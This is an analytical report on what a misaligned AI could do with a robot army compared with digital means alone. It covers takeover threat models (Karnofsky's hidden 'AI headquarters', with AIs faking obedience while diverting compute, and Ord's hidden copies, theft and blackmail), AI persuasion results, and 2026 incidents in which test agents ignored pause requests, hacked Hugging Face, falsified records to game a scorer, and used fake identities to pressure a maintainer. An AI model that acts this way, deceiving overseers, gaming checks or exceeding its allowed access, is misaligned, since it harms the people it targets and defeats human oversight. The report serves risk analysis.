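# What a misaligned AI could do to humanity with a robot army and with digital actions alone

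## The question, and what has to be compared

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. One of the main questions in the study of AI risk is how much harm such a system could do to humanity, up to killing everyone. Much of the debate concerns the fact that an AI is software and cannot move physical objects by itself. Doubters see this as a reason to worry less. Others reply that an AI could do serious harm through hacking, money and persuasion alone, or that people will build the robots anyway.

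To see what a robot army adds, we can compare one AI, with the same skills and goals, in two situations. In the first, it runs in a data centre with only a network connection. It can send messages, move money, write code and run that code on any computer it can get into. This is a digital-only system. In the second, it also commands a robot army of a million machines that can fly, drive, lift and shoot. "Robot army" here means any large body of machines acting physically under an AI's direction, whether drones, vehicles, factory arms or humanoids. The AI with the army can do everything the digital-only system can, so the robots can hardly make it weaker, unless people see the army growing and react sooner. The question is which harms the army makes possible, quicker or more certain, and what it would need in factories, electricity, repair and time.

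This comparison assumes an AI that wants to do harm and does not address how likely such an AI is. "Wants" is shorthand, because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out, an AI can behave catastrophically without being conscious or hostile, for instance by pursuing a badly specified objective.

Sienicki and Sienicki also address the objection that "AI has no body". They argue that a body is one channel of influence among several, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. What an AI can do physically depends on which actions its interfaces permit and what constrains them. A robot body widens the options, but an AI without one can still have serious influence. This is a fair reply to the objection as people usually put it, but it doesn't settle how much difference a body makes, which is what the two sides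 disagree about. Sienicki and Sienicki are also cautious about the digital channels. They cite two research systems, ReAct and Toolformer, in which language models learned to use software tools, but add that neither result establishes reliable operation of critical infrastructure.

This question is easy to confuse with a related one, whether anything needs a body to be intelligent. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) argues that intelligence does not require a body, and that a system can accomplish its goals without physical intuition if its environment is not physical. But people, power stations and chip factories are physical, so however intelligent an AI is, it needs people or machines to physically act on them.

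### Robots, and how much they do alone

An actuator is a part or machine that turns a command into motion or force, such as an electric motor or a motorised valve. The international standard ISO 8373:2021 defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with actuators and "a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. *Definition Service Robots 2026*, from the industry's own body, the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), explains the standard. A machine that a person steers entirely by remote control counts only as a "robotic device".

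Robots range from remotely controlled to fully independent. *Assessing the Search and Rescue Domain as an Applied and Realistic Benchmark* (2019) defines three levels in this range. A human controls every function of a teleoperated robot over a continuous data link. A semi-autonomous robot handles some functions, often low-level ones, while the human keeps high-level control. A fully autonomous robot completes its entire mission without human intervention.

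These categories matter less for an AI commander than for a factory owner, because the AI could operate the robots itself. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that Astra, an OpenAI language model not designed for the physical world, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when someone connects it to a robotic arm and a video feed. Purpose-built systems connect models to robots more closely. *open questions in physical ai safety* describes models that turn camera images into a list of objects, models that break "clear the table" into a sequence of skills, and models that go straight from images and instructions to motor commands. Some of the newest models each control several kinds of robot body, so an army of different robots would not necessarily need a separate model for every type.

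What the machines manage by themselves today varies a great deal by kind:

- **Factory arms.** The simplest repeat a fixed sequence of motions, without sensing or deciding anything, as *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) describes. They need no operator while they work, and they do nothing else until someone reprograms them.
- **Delivery vehicles.** Some drive themselves most of the time. According to Hindustan Times, some companies pay workers in low-wage countries to watch over small fleets and step in.
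- **Humanoids.** These can run and dance, and they struggle with objects. A Figure 02 humanoid worked at BMW's Spartanburg plant for eleven months and loaded 90,000 sheet-metal parts, always in the same operation and in a space prepared for it, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*. In late 2025 the company Physical Intelligence had robots attempt chores such as peeling an orange. They succeeded 52% of the time and took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of them, as Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) recounts.
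- **Military drones.** In the war between Russia and Ukraine a human usually picks the target, and on some drones software then steers the last stretch. McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, writes that such AI-guided drones are reportedly a small percentage of the millions that both sides have deployed. A few Russian drones, of a type called V2U, appear to choose targets with no operator at all.

So what "a million machines" means depends on the kind of machine. A million is a fifth of the 5 million industrial robots that IFR counted at work in 2025. It is also about fifty years of humanoid production at the 2025 rate, since manufacturers shipped only about 20,000 that year, according to the estimate in Khaleej Times' *China’s humanoid robots aren’t smart enough to take your job* (2026). Russia and Ukraine have already passed a million drones. IFR's figures leave out military machines and nearly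 all drones, so they cover little of the hardware that would matter most in a fight.

### Severe damage, takeover, extinction

Severe damage is harm on the scale of a great war or worse, after which the surviving humans still decide what happens next. Takeover means that an AI or group of AIs gains control over the world's future and humans cannot take that control back, whether or not they survive. Extinction is the death of every human.

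In public debate, people often switch between these outcomes and treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Sienicki and Sienicki object to this, though their own list is slightly different: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment. Disempowerment is similar to takeover but broader, because it includes cases where no AI seizes control and people gradually delegate decisions until they have no realistic way to take them back. An irreversible collapse in which no AI rules the survivors counts here as an extreme form of severe damage.

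Extinction is much harder to cause than a catastrophe, because a disaster could kill billions of people and still leave survivors. Sienicki and Sienicki note that human populations live far apart and depend on infrastructure to different degrees, so a process that wrecked the world's institutions would need some additional mechanism to kill everyone who remained. An AI that had destroyed every large city would still have to kill people in mountain villages, on ships at sea and on remote islands. Whether it would need robots to kill them is a separate question from whether it would need robots to destroy the cities.

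A lasting takeover and human extinction could each happen without the other. After a takeover, people might still be numerous and materially comfortable. An AI could also, in principle, kill everyone and then shut down itself when the power stations failed. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls an AI self-sufficient if it could avoid that shutdown because it and its machines could maintain and multiply themselves without any humans.

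### Destroying, holding, keeping things running

The physical work behind these outcomes comes in three kinds, and a machine that is good at one may be useless at another.

Destroying things and killing people can take seconds, and the machine that does it doesn't have to work afterward. For example, a drone sent to strike a fuel depot only has to hit it once.

Holding places and compelling people requires a physical presence. Someone or something has to guard the data centre, close the road, disarm the police and make reluctant people work, and keep doing it. Armies have always used infantry for this. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that machines increasingly hold Ukraine's front line, but governing a town would require more than holding a trench line against soldiers.

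Another factor is upkeep, the work that keeps power, chips and machines running. An AI needs electricity and working computers for as long as it exists, and people now do most of the repair work behind both, though some owners want robots to do more of it. In April 2026 the Chinese utility State Grid announced plans to spend $1 billion on humanoids, two-armed robots and robot dogs for grid maintenance and substation inspections, according to Khaleej Times. But the same article quotes executives and researchers who say that humanoids still struggle whenever a job departs from the programmed routine. Upkeep also overlaps with growth. If machines could build and run the factories that make more machines, physical production might grow very fast, in what some writers call an industrial explosion. The usual measure of its pace is the doubling time, which is how long a stock, such as the number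 of robots, takes to double.

A digital-only system has no actuators of its own. *Embodied AI* (2025), a paper on robots and policy, points out that purely virtual AI can cause harm, but not directly in the physical world. For each of the three jobs, such a system therefore has to take over someone else's machines or use human intermediaries. The machines include industrial control systems, which are the computers that run physical infrastructure such as power grids, pumps and chemical works. The intermediaries are people who do physical work for the system because it pays, deceives or coerces them, or because they are willing.

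| Physical job | Hacked machines | Human intermediaries | Robot army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying things and people | Sabotage through the controls of a power grid or factory | People it hires or tricks into an attack; governments it pushes towards war | Attacks directly |
| Holding places and compelling people | Locks, cameras, bank accounts, electricity supply | Police, soldiers or guards who follow its orders, knowingly or not | Guards, patrols, makes arrests |
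| Keeping power, chips and machines running | Plant that is already automated, until a part fails | The technicians who do the work today | Does the repairs, including repairs to the robots |

An AI that has to work through hacked machines or people faces limits with both. A hacked machine can make only the movements it was designed to make, it stays where its owner put it, and its owner can shut it off. People are far more versatile and have better hands than any robot, but they can refuse, tell others, make mistakes, or change their minds when they learn they are working for an AI. The AI's own robots would do none of these things, but they would break down, and each one would add to the maintenance work.

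An AI that starts out digital-only may also gain control of robots later, so the two situations are not fully separate. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists ways this could happen: hacking, social engineering (tricking people into giving access), or waiting for companies to put the AI in charge of a fleet. One reason the US Federal Communications Commission banned imports of many Chinese mobile robots in July 2026 was a flaw in Unitree's machines that an attacker could use to take control remotely, as Clubic's *Les robots humanoïdes dans les usines automobiles* reports.

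### How able the AI is, and whether people resist

This report must consider two levels of AI ability separately. The first is an AI about as able as a skilled human, with thousands or millions of copies running at once. The second, often called superintelligence, is an AI far better than any human at science, planning and persuasion.

Having many copies helps an AI less than the raw count suggests. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that every copy needs hardware and energy, and that copies may coordinate badly and can share the same weakness. They also argue that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent, since it can hold a consequential role without outperforming humans at everything. They add that this does not show that a moderately capable system could cause an existential catastrophe.

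Robots could be worth either less or more to a more capable AI. A superintelligence might be so good at hacking, persuasion or inventing weapons that an army would add little. But it would also get more out of each robot. If Anyone Builds It argues that software holds today's robots back more than hardware does. If so, a much more capable AI would make existing robots much better workers. Still, better software cannot give a robotic hand a sense of touch that its hardware lacks. Ludovic Righetti, who runs a robotics lab at New York University, told Hindustan Times that robotic hands can be extremely dexterous but still cannot match the sensitivity of human hands.

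Resistance matters at least as much. As long as people suspect nothing, or do not mind, technicians keep the power on and an AI does not need machines to replace them. Once people fight back, technicians walk out, guards switch sides and engineers cut cables. Sienicki and Sienicki use "strategic competence" to mean the ability to prevail against opponents who adapt, which is a different skill from solving technical problems. They ask anyone who proposes a scenario in which an AI overcomes such opposition to explain why it would have the relevant abilities.

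Opponents can also attack the link between an AI and its robots. In Ukraine, jamming affects both satellite navigation and control channels, and a drone may lose contact with its operator in mid-flight. According to UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, onboard software can then do some of the operator's work but cannot yet fully replace the operator. An AI directing its army from a distant data centre could lose contact in the same way, and each robot would then need enough onboard ability to carry on without it.

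## The argument that an AI would not need bodies

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, replies to people who doubt that software could overpower humanity. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, sets aside why AI systems might turn on people and asks only whether they would win. By winning he means they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. This covers both extinction and takeover, so someone who accepts his conclusion still doesn't know which to expect.

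Older versions of the argument relied on superintelligence. Karnofsky recaps the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, in which an AI far beyond human ability hacks the world's software, manipulates people and invents weapons that it can build quickly and cheaply. Karnofsky's own version assumes much less. His AIs can do what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and their advantage is that there are so many of them.

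### Hundreds of millions of copies

The unit of computing work here is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single sum that a chip performs. Training an AI takes an enormous number of these, and running the finished system takes far fewer. Karnofsky draws on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing it would take to train and to run an AI able to transform the economy. He assumes about 10^30 FLOP to train the first human-level system and 10^14 FLOP per second to run one copy of it. For the same amount of computing that went into training, the developer could get

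$$\frac{10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}}{10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}} = 10^{16}\ \text{seconds} \approx 300\ \text{million years}$$

of running time. That is roughly 300 million copies working for a year each, or about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the training run took a year, the same chips could run all 300 million at once.

Karnofsky chose these numbers for an AI that arrives fairly soon, around 2036. His training figure is ten times the report's central estimate of the computing available by then, and his figure for running a copy is a tenth of its central estimate. He says that the report's central assumptions would give even more copies. The number of copies depends on the ratio between the computing used for training and the computing needed to run each copy. If a copy needed a hundred times more computing to do one person's work, the same total computing would run 3 million copies,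 still more than the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves.

The copies then earn money, for example by trading on financial markets, and use it to rent more hardware. They also research ways to run more copies on the same chips. Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepts that this makes things harder for the AIs, but he thinks they would get around it by securing a site of their own, an "AI headquarters". Human allies could rent the servers and buy the land, so that the site officially belongs to people. AIs inside a company could exploit security holes to appear obedient and hard at work to its managers, while most of the computing power goes to the AIs' own project. They could also threaten a chief executive or make a deal with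 a government. Once the site had enough weapons and allies, other countries might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small states today. He also thinks that keeping the number of AIs low wouldn't remove the danger, because one AI that broke into enough servers could start the same process from a few copies.

However, the headquarters Karnofsky describes also contains factories that build robots, drones and other military equipment. He expects that by then AIs may already be operating large numbers of cars, robots and military aircraft for their owners. He is therefore arguing that AIs don't need bodies at the start, because a large digital population can acquire them. Until they do, they rely on people, so the strength of the argument depends on how much control they have over those people.

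### Words instead of robots

In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), an excerpt from his book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord calls it a "major misconception" that an AI would need robots to seize control. Without robots, an AI can produce only words, pictures and sounds, but Ord thinks these are exactly what taking control requires. He points out that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan used words to convince millions of other people to fight for them.

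In one possible path that Ord describes, an AI hides thousands of backup copies on badly secured computers around the world, so that nobody can delete them all. It then takes over millions more machines, uses them to empty bank accounts, and uses the stolen money, blackmail or propaganda to get people to work for it. Ord says the AI is then as powerful as a well-funded criminal underworld and much harder to eliminate. Human criminals have already done all of this over the internet, and in 2026 AI agents also broke into real organisations' computers.

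Ord has less evidence for the next step, from criminal underworld to ruler of the world. He suggests that the AI might manipulate the leaders of great powers, develop new weapons, or have its human followers cripple everyone else with weapons of mass destruction. No criminal gang has done anything like this. The dictators are also an imperfect precedent, because their soldiers and police knew who they were working for and often expected a share of the gains. They do show that a ruler doesn't need to be physically strong. An AI in their position could also rely on other people's bodies, though it would need a great many of them.

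Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a broader version of the case on If Anyone Builds It. They say an AI could get people to help it by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking, and they compare this to crime bosses running their empires from prison. They add that an AI could also take over robots that people had built. But they think a superintelligence might need very little help from people or robots, and that a couple of assistants with access to a biology laboratory might be enough.

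### Microscopic machines

In the most ambitious version of the argument, a superintelligence designs molecules that assemble themselves into tiny machines. It orders the ingredients from commercial laboratories and gets someone who doesn't know their purpose to combine them. The first crude machines build better ones, and these multiply until they can do physical work, or kill people, on any scale. They would be a robot army too small to see. The AI would skip the years of building ordinary factories and would need human help only at the beginning.

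In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares call trees "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood" and conclude that an intelligence that understood biochemistry well enough could build such factories for its own purposes. They think the main obstacle is understanding the language of DNA and RNA, and their "best wild guess" is that a superintelligence would manage this in less than a week. The journalist Timothy B. Lee quotes these passages in a critical review, Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*.

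Chemists and physicists have argued about artificial molecular machines since the engineer Eric Drexler popularised the idea in the 1980s. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that atoms bond with whatever touches them, so a tool that picked up an atom would often be unable to release it. The tools would also be made of atoms, so it would be hard to fit several around a single reaction. Drexler replied that enzymes already bring molecules together without such tools. Another objection is that gears and levers that work at our scale may jam or bend in a tiny machine, because surrounding molecules constantly knock it about and its surfaces cling to each other.

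Living cells cope with these problems, but they have soft parts, usually work in water, and need a steady supply of food. Cells are molecular machines that copy themselves, but it doesn't follow that anyone could design such machines to also be fast, tough, and able to feed on whatever is around them.

Lee raises the separate problem of getting the design right. He notes that Yudkowsky and Soares describe AI models as "grown" rather than crafted, and as too complex for anyone, however clever, to predict in detail. Lee thinks the same is true of living organisms. If so, even a superintelligence would have to test its designs in the real world, which is slow and often goes wrong, and each round of tests would need someone to do the laboratory work. A superintelligence might need far fewer experiments than human scientists do, but nobody knows how many fewer.

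Yudkowsky once wrongly claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", according to *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025). Shariatmadari adds that an overconfident serial doom-monger can still be right. If the nanotechnology route worked, an AI would have little use for large robots, but there is less evidence for it than for hacking or persuasion.

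### How persuasive AI already is

An AI that can't build tiny machines has to rely on people for most physical work, so it matters how well AI can influence them. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments that tested persuasion on 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with either an AI or a human who was trying to persuade them. The researchers didn't tell them which it was. Afterward the participants rated the statement again. The researchers measured each persuader's effect against a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

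All the human persuaders except the randomly chosen members of the public could win prizes of up to £1,000. The selected members of the public were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had entered a persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and were paid to research them for about eight hours.

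| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected members of the public | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AIs, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved people by about 13 points on average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group. Hackenburg and colleagues then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results.

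The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate ones did. Participants also mostly could not tell which claims were false, which would help an AI trying to deceive them.

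The fourth experiment, on charitable giving, comes closer to recruitment because it measured what people did. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by less than 7.

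The effects faded, though. Five to ten months later, when the researchers recontacted people from the first three experiments, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Giving up part of a £1 bonus is a far smaller act than sabotaging a power station or guarding a data centre for a hostile AI. The participants were paid volunteers, and the request carried no danger or shame. The effect also faded over time, which would make it harder for an AI to keep followers, although it could talk to the same people every day. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers should test whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect.

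However, an AI looking for helpers doesn't need to persuade the average person. If only one working-age adult in 100,000 would knowingly do something serious for it, that would still be about 50,000 people worldwide, and an AI with millions of copies could talk to many candidates at once. But an open request to 100,000 people would produce up to 99,999 witnesses, and only a few of them would need to call the police to expose it. The AI would do better to pick its candidates carefully or hide what it was asking for.

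### When people have acted on an AI's words

Yudkowsky and Soares mention three cases from outside the laboratory on If Anyone Builds It. In one, AI models planned an interactive storytelling event and invited people to it. In another, a language model led hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist. In the third, OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, a model that tended to flatter its users, and large numbers of them demanded it back, which surprised some of the company's researchers.

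All three cases are mild. People went to a parade because they wanted to see one, and going took an afternoon. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that neither GPT-4o nor the model behind the parade was trying to gather followers, and that a capable AI that tried could get much more. That may be true, but the cases show only that people will do small and pleasant things because of what an AI tells them. The GPT-4o case is more relevant to loyalty, because those users knew they were dealing with an AI and took its side against the company that ran it. So an AI wouldn't always have to pretend to be human to win people over.

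Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold text conversations with the public. People set the goals of these conversations.

### Why intelligence may not bring power

Lee accepts that AI may surpass human intelligence, but in his review of the book he says the weakest part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is the step from great intelligence to great power over the physical world. He argues that governments and large companies already control the resources, while a rogue AI would start with almost none.

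Lee's main examples are scientists of the Second World War. Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard helped the United States build the atomic bomb, and Alan Turing helped Britain read encrypted German messages. None of them gained much political power, and less brilliant leaders stayed in charge throughout. He argues that this was because each project needed resources that only a government could mobilise, such as huge plants to enrich uranium.

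These examples are limited evidence because the scientists weren't trying to take over. We can learn little from them about what would have happened if millions of copies of Fermi had been secretly working against Roosevelt. Szilard's story even partly supports the other side. He drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt about atomic weapons, and the government later built an enormous industry around an idea brought to it by a few physicists who owned none of the machinery. But the government decided where the bombs went, and an AI that persuaded a state to build weapons would face the same problem unless it could also control the people or software in charge of those weapons.

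Lee's other main argument is that people would have AI on their side too. He expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly smarter than the smartest people, with rivals of similar ability a few months behind. A rogue AI would then have to beat "humans advised by the second-best AI". Karnofsky, answering a similar objection, argues that a balance of power doesn't help if the AIs coordinate with each other toward shared goals that humans don't have. So they disagree mainly about whether people could trust the AI advisers, which has little to do with whether an AI needs a body.

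Lee has also answered Karnofsky in a reply to readers of his newsletter, Understanding AI. He assumes the AI has a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers, and asks how it would build an army. Almost anywhere in the developed world, a large factory needs a permit, and local officials will want to meet the chief executive. The workers would realise what they were making, and some would tell the government. On a deserted island, the AI would first have to build ports and airports, which might take years, and the US government would wonder about the deliveries. Small secret workshops around the world could make small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would require heavier equipment.

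Supplying a robot army would also be a problem. Discussing a proposal for self-replicating robot factories, Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* points out that nobody can produce much more of one advanced product without producing more of all its components. An AI that wanted a secret army would therefore need a large part of the ordinary economy to help build it without noticing.

Lee's argument is a strong objection to a secret army but a much weaker one to an open army, because arms manufacturers already have permits and their workers already know they are making weapons. An AI that customers trusted to run such machines wouldn't have to hide the factory. The argument also has little bearing on severe damage by other means, since sabotage or a war between states doesn't require the AI to build anything.

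Some sceptics doubt that any one system would be good at enough things to take over. In the discussion under *The Bullseye Framework*, an essay against AI doom on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argues that taking control over humans has a lot in common with running a multinational company, which people will probably want AIs to be able to do. The participant asks which of the necessary abilities an AI would lack. The reply is that conquering the world would require being close to the best in many fields at once, from research to running large organisations, and that hardly any human comes close to that. But an AI, unlike a single human, could be copied, and each copy could specialise in a different field.

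### Allies, and how long they stay

Small groups have sometimes taken over large societies with other people's help. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, describes three examples in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons, to conquer an empire of several million people. He took the Aztec emperor hostage and ruled through him until a rebellion drove the Spaniards out of the capital. By the final assault in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule. Francisco Pizarro entered Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers, kidnapped the emperor at a meeting after promising peace, and later governed through puppet rulers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers,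 but by 1513 he and his local allies had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did.

Kokotajlo attributes these victories to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy. He suspects that the conquerors' real advantage was experience, since their countrymen had done something similar before. For AI, he imagines a war fought entirely by humans, in which one of the two sides has AI advisers. That side wins, and by the end its advisers have become the real rulers, using obedient humans to put down rebellions by the rest.

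The most common objection is that disease accounts for much of the Europeans' success. The first commenter on Kokotajlo's post argues that smallpox and other Old World diseases had shattered American societies, and that Europeans failed to conquer African states until the late 19th century because Africans already had immunity. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor and his successor before Pizarro arrived, which led to a civil war. Kokotajlo responded by limiting his claim to times of chaos, then withdrew the limit after reading three long history books. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he says again that his overall opinion hasn't changed. His best counterexample is Afonso, who succeeded without a plague or a civil war. But Afonso wanted ports rather than whole empires, and he had more support from home than Cortés or Pizarro had.

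The sources are another difficulty. Kokotajlo says he is not a historian, and Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that the Spanish accounts recast the conquest as a just war. Accounts by the victors are weak evidence of how cunning they were. Since around 99% of the army in the final assault was local, we could just as well describe the conquest as a war among the peoples of Mexico in which one side used some well-armed foreigners.

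A digital-only AI would also lack soldiers, which all three conquerors brought with them. Cortés and Pizarro each used theirs to seize an emperor. A commenter on Understanding AI argues that without the guns they brought, Europeans would have needed decades to make any in the Americas. A small robot force might play the part of those first few hundred soldiers by guarding a key site or holding a hostage while human allies did most of the other work.

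The conquistadors needed their allies to stay loyal only until it was too late to change sides. Some of Cortés's allies abandoned him during the war, and Pizarro's puppet ruler Manco Inca escaped and led a rebellion that destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But enough of the others stayed, in Mexico partly because they hated the Aztecs more than they feared the Spaniards. After the victory there, the Spaniards broke their treaties and made themselves masters of their former allies too.

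An AI that wanted to rule could exploit human conflicts in the same way. It could offer one country victory over another or, as Karnofsky suggests, promise its helpers better treatment once it is in charge. Some people might accept knowing what the AI intended. The offer would be worthless to people who knew the AI wanted everyone dead, because they and their families would die too. A few might still agree, but an AI aiming at extinction would mostly have to rely on people who didn't know what they were helping it do.

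People could do a lot of work for an AI without knowing it. A reader of Lee's newsletter gives the example of a large Amazon warehouse controlled by a rogue AI, where workers would keep packing the items listed on the computer and sending them to the address on the label. Another commenter doubts that such tricks would be enough to take over the world. They would work best for a single act of destruction, which may be over before anyone understands it. Deceiving the guards of an occupied city for years would be much harder, because they would see every day what they were enforcing.

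## What AI agents confined to networks did in 2026

In Ord's account, an AI's path to power starts with breaking into computers it has no right to use. In July 2026, AI agents did something similar during tests at OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. An agent is a language model that works on a task by itself, running commands and reading the results. These agents attacked real companies and people using only a network connection, though nobody had told them to.

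### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents at OpenAI were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and away from each other. Most of the trouble came from an internal model that the company had trained to be very persistent and never meant to release. Some of the tasks were also impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other.

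On 8 July, agents that were stuck began leaving messages for each other in a shared store of software packages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that one agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI describes agents that ignored requests to pause and blocked each other's work, but METR concluded that the agents still reached milestones they could not have reached alone.

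Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had got it, so they searched for information about the scorer in places including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. On 10 July an agent found 14 publicly visible Hugging Face login credentials, and by the next afternoon about 700 agents were attacking the company. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one small part of its system to administrator-level control in several groups of servers. OpenAI says that they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging.

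The attack died down before OpenAI knew about it. Many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and the message board was much quieter by the end of 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. On 20 July, the company linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped the tests and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 25 July, it had shut down the main model entirely.

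The agents got deep into a company's systems within half a day, but it was nine days before people worked out whose agents they were. Once OpenAI knew, it could stop them because they were running on computers it controlled. They had nothing like the independent headquarters that Karnofsky describes.

The agents also had no destructive goal. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The effort didn't even improve the agents' scores. Agents trying to do damage could probably have deleted or corrupted a great deal with the same access, but the incident doesn't show how much Hugging Face could have restored from backups.

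An AI planning a takeover would need to stay hidden, and some of the agents looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, mostly aimed at fooling the automated scorer. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same investigation, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

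### Fake identities and a real maintainer

The agents at AISI did try to deceive humans. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. The agents were supposed to attack a simulated network, but in ten of the runs they took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they didn't have to break out of a sandbox.

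In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It researched the people who ran the project, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent messages and files to other people to get them to run harmful code, and one suspicious recipient opened the code in an isolated environment. Another agent left public notes offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

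AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. It found no real-world harm. AISI says a mistake in the instructions led some agents to believe they couldn't solve the task without going outside it, though agents sometimes misbehaved even with correct instructions. It can't yet tell when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

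The experiments on persuasion measured how well AI changes opinions when researchers ask it to. At AISI, an agent decided on its own to try to recruit a human, because it needed a maintainer to approve its code. It failed, which AISI attributes more to human vigilance than to any technical barrier. But the maintainer had a professional reason to be suspicious of strangers offering code, and many people an AI might approach would have no such reason.

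### Success rates against test networks

AISI uses cyber ranges to measure how often agents succeed, since we can't learn that from incidents. A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent has to take over in a long series of steps. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that an expert would need 20 hours to complete its 32 steps. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes another range, Cooling Tower, as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

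In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model did better and also completed another range, Cooling Tower, for the first time. Neither range has anyone defending it, and the designers of The Last Ones planted a route for the attacker to find.

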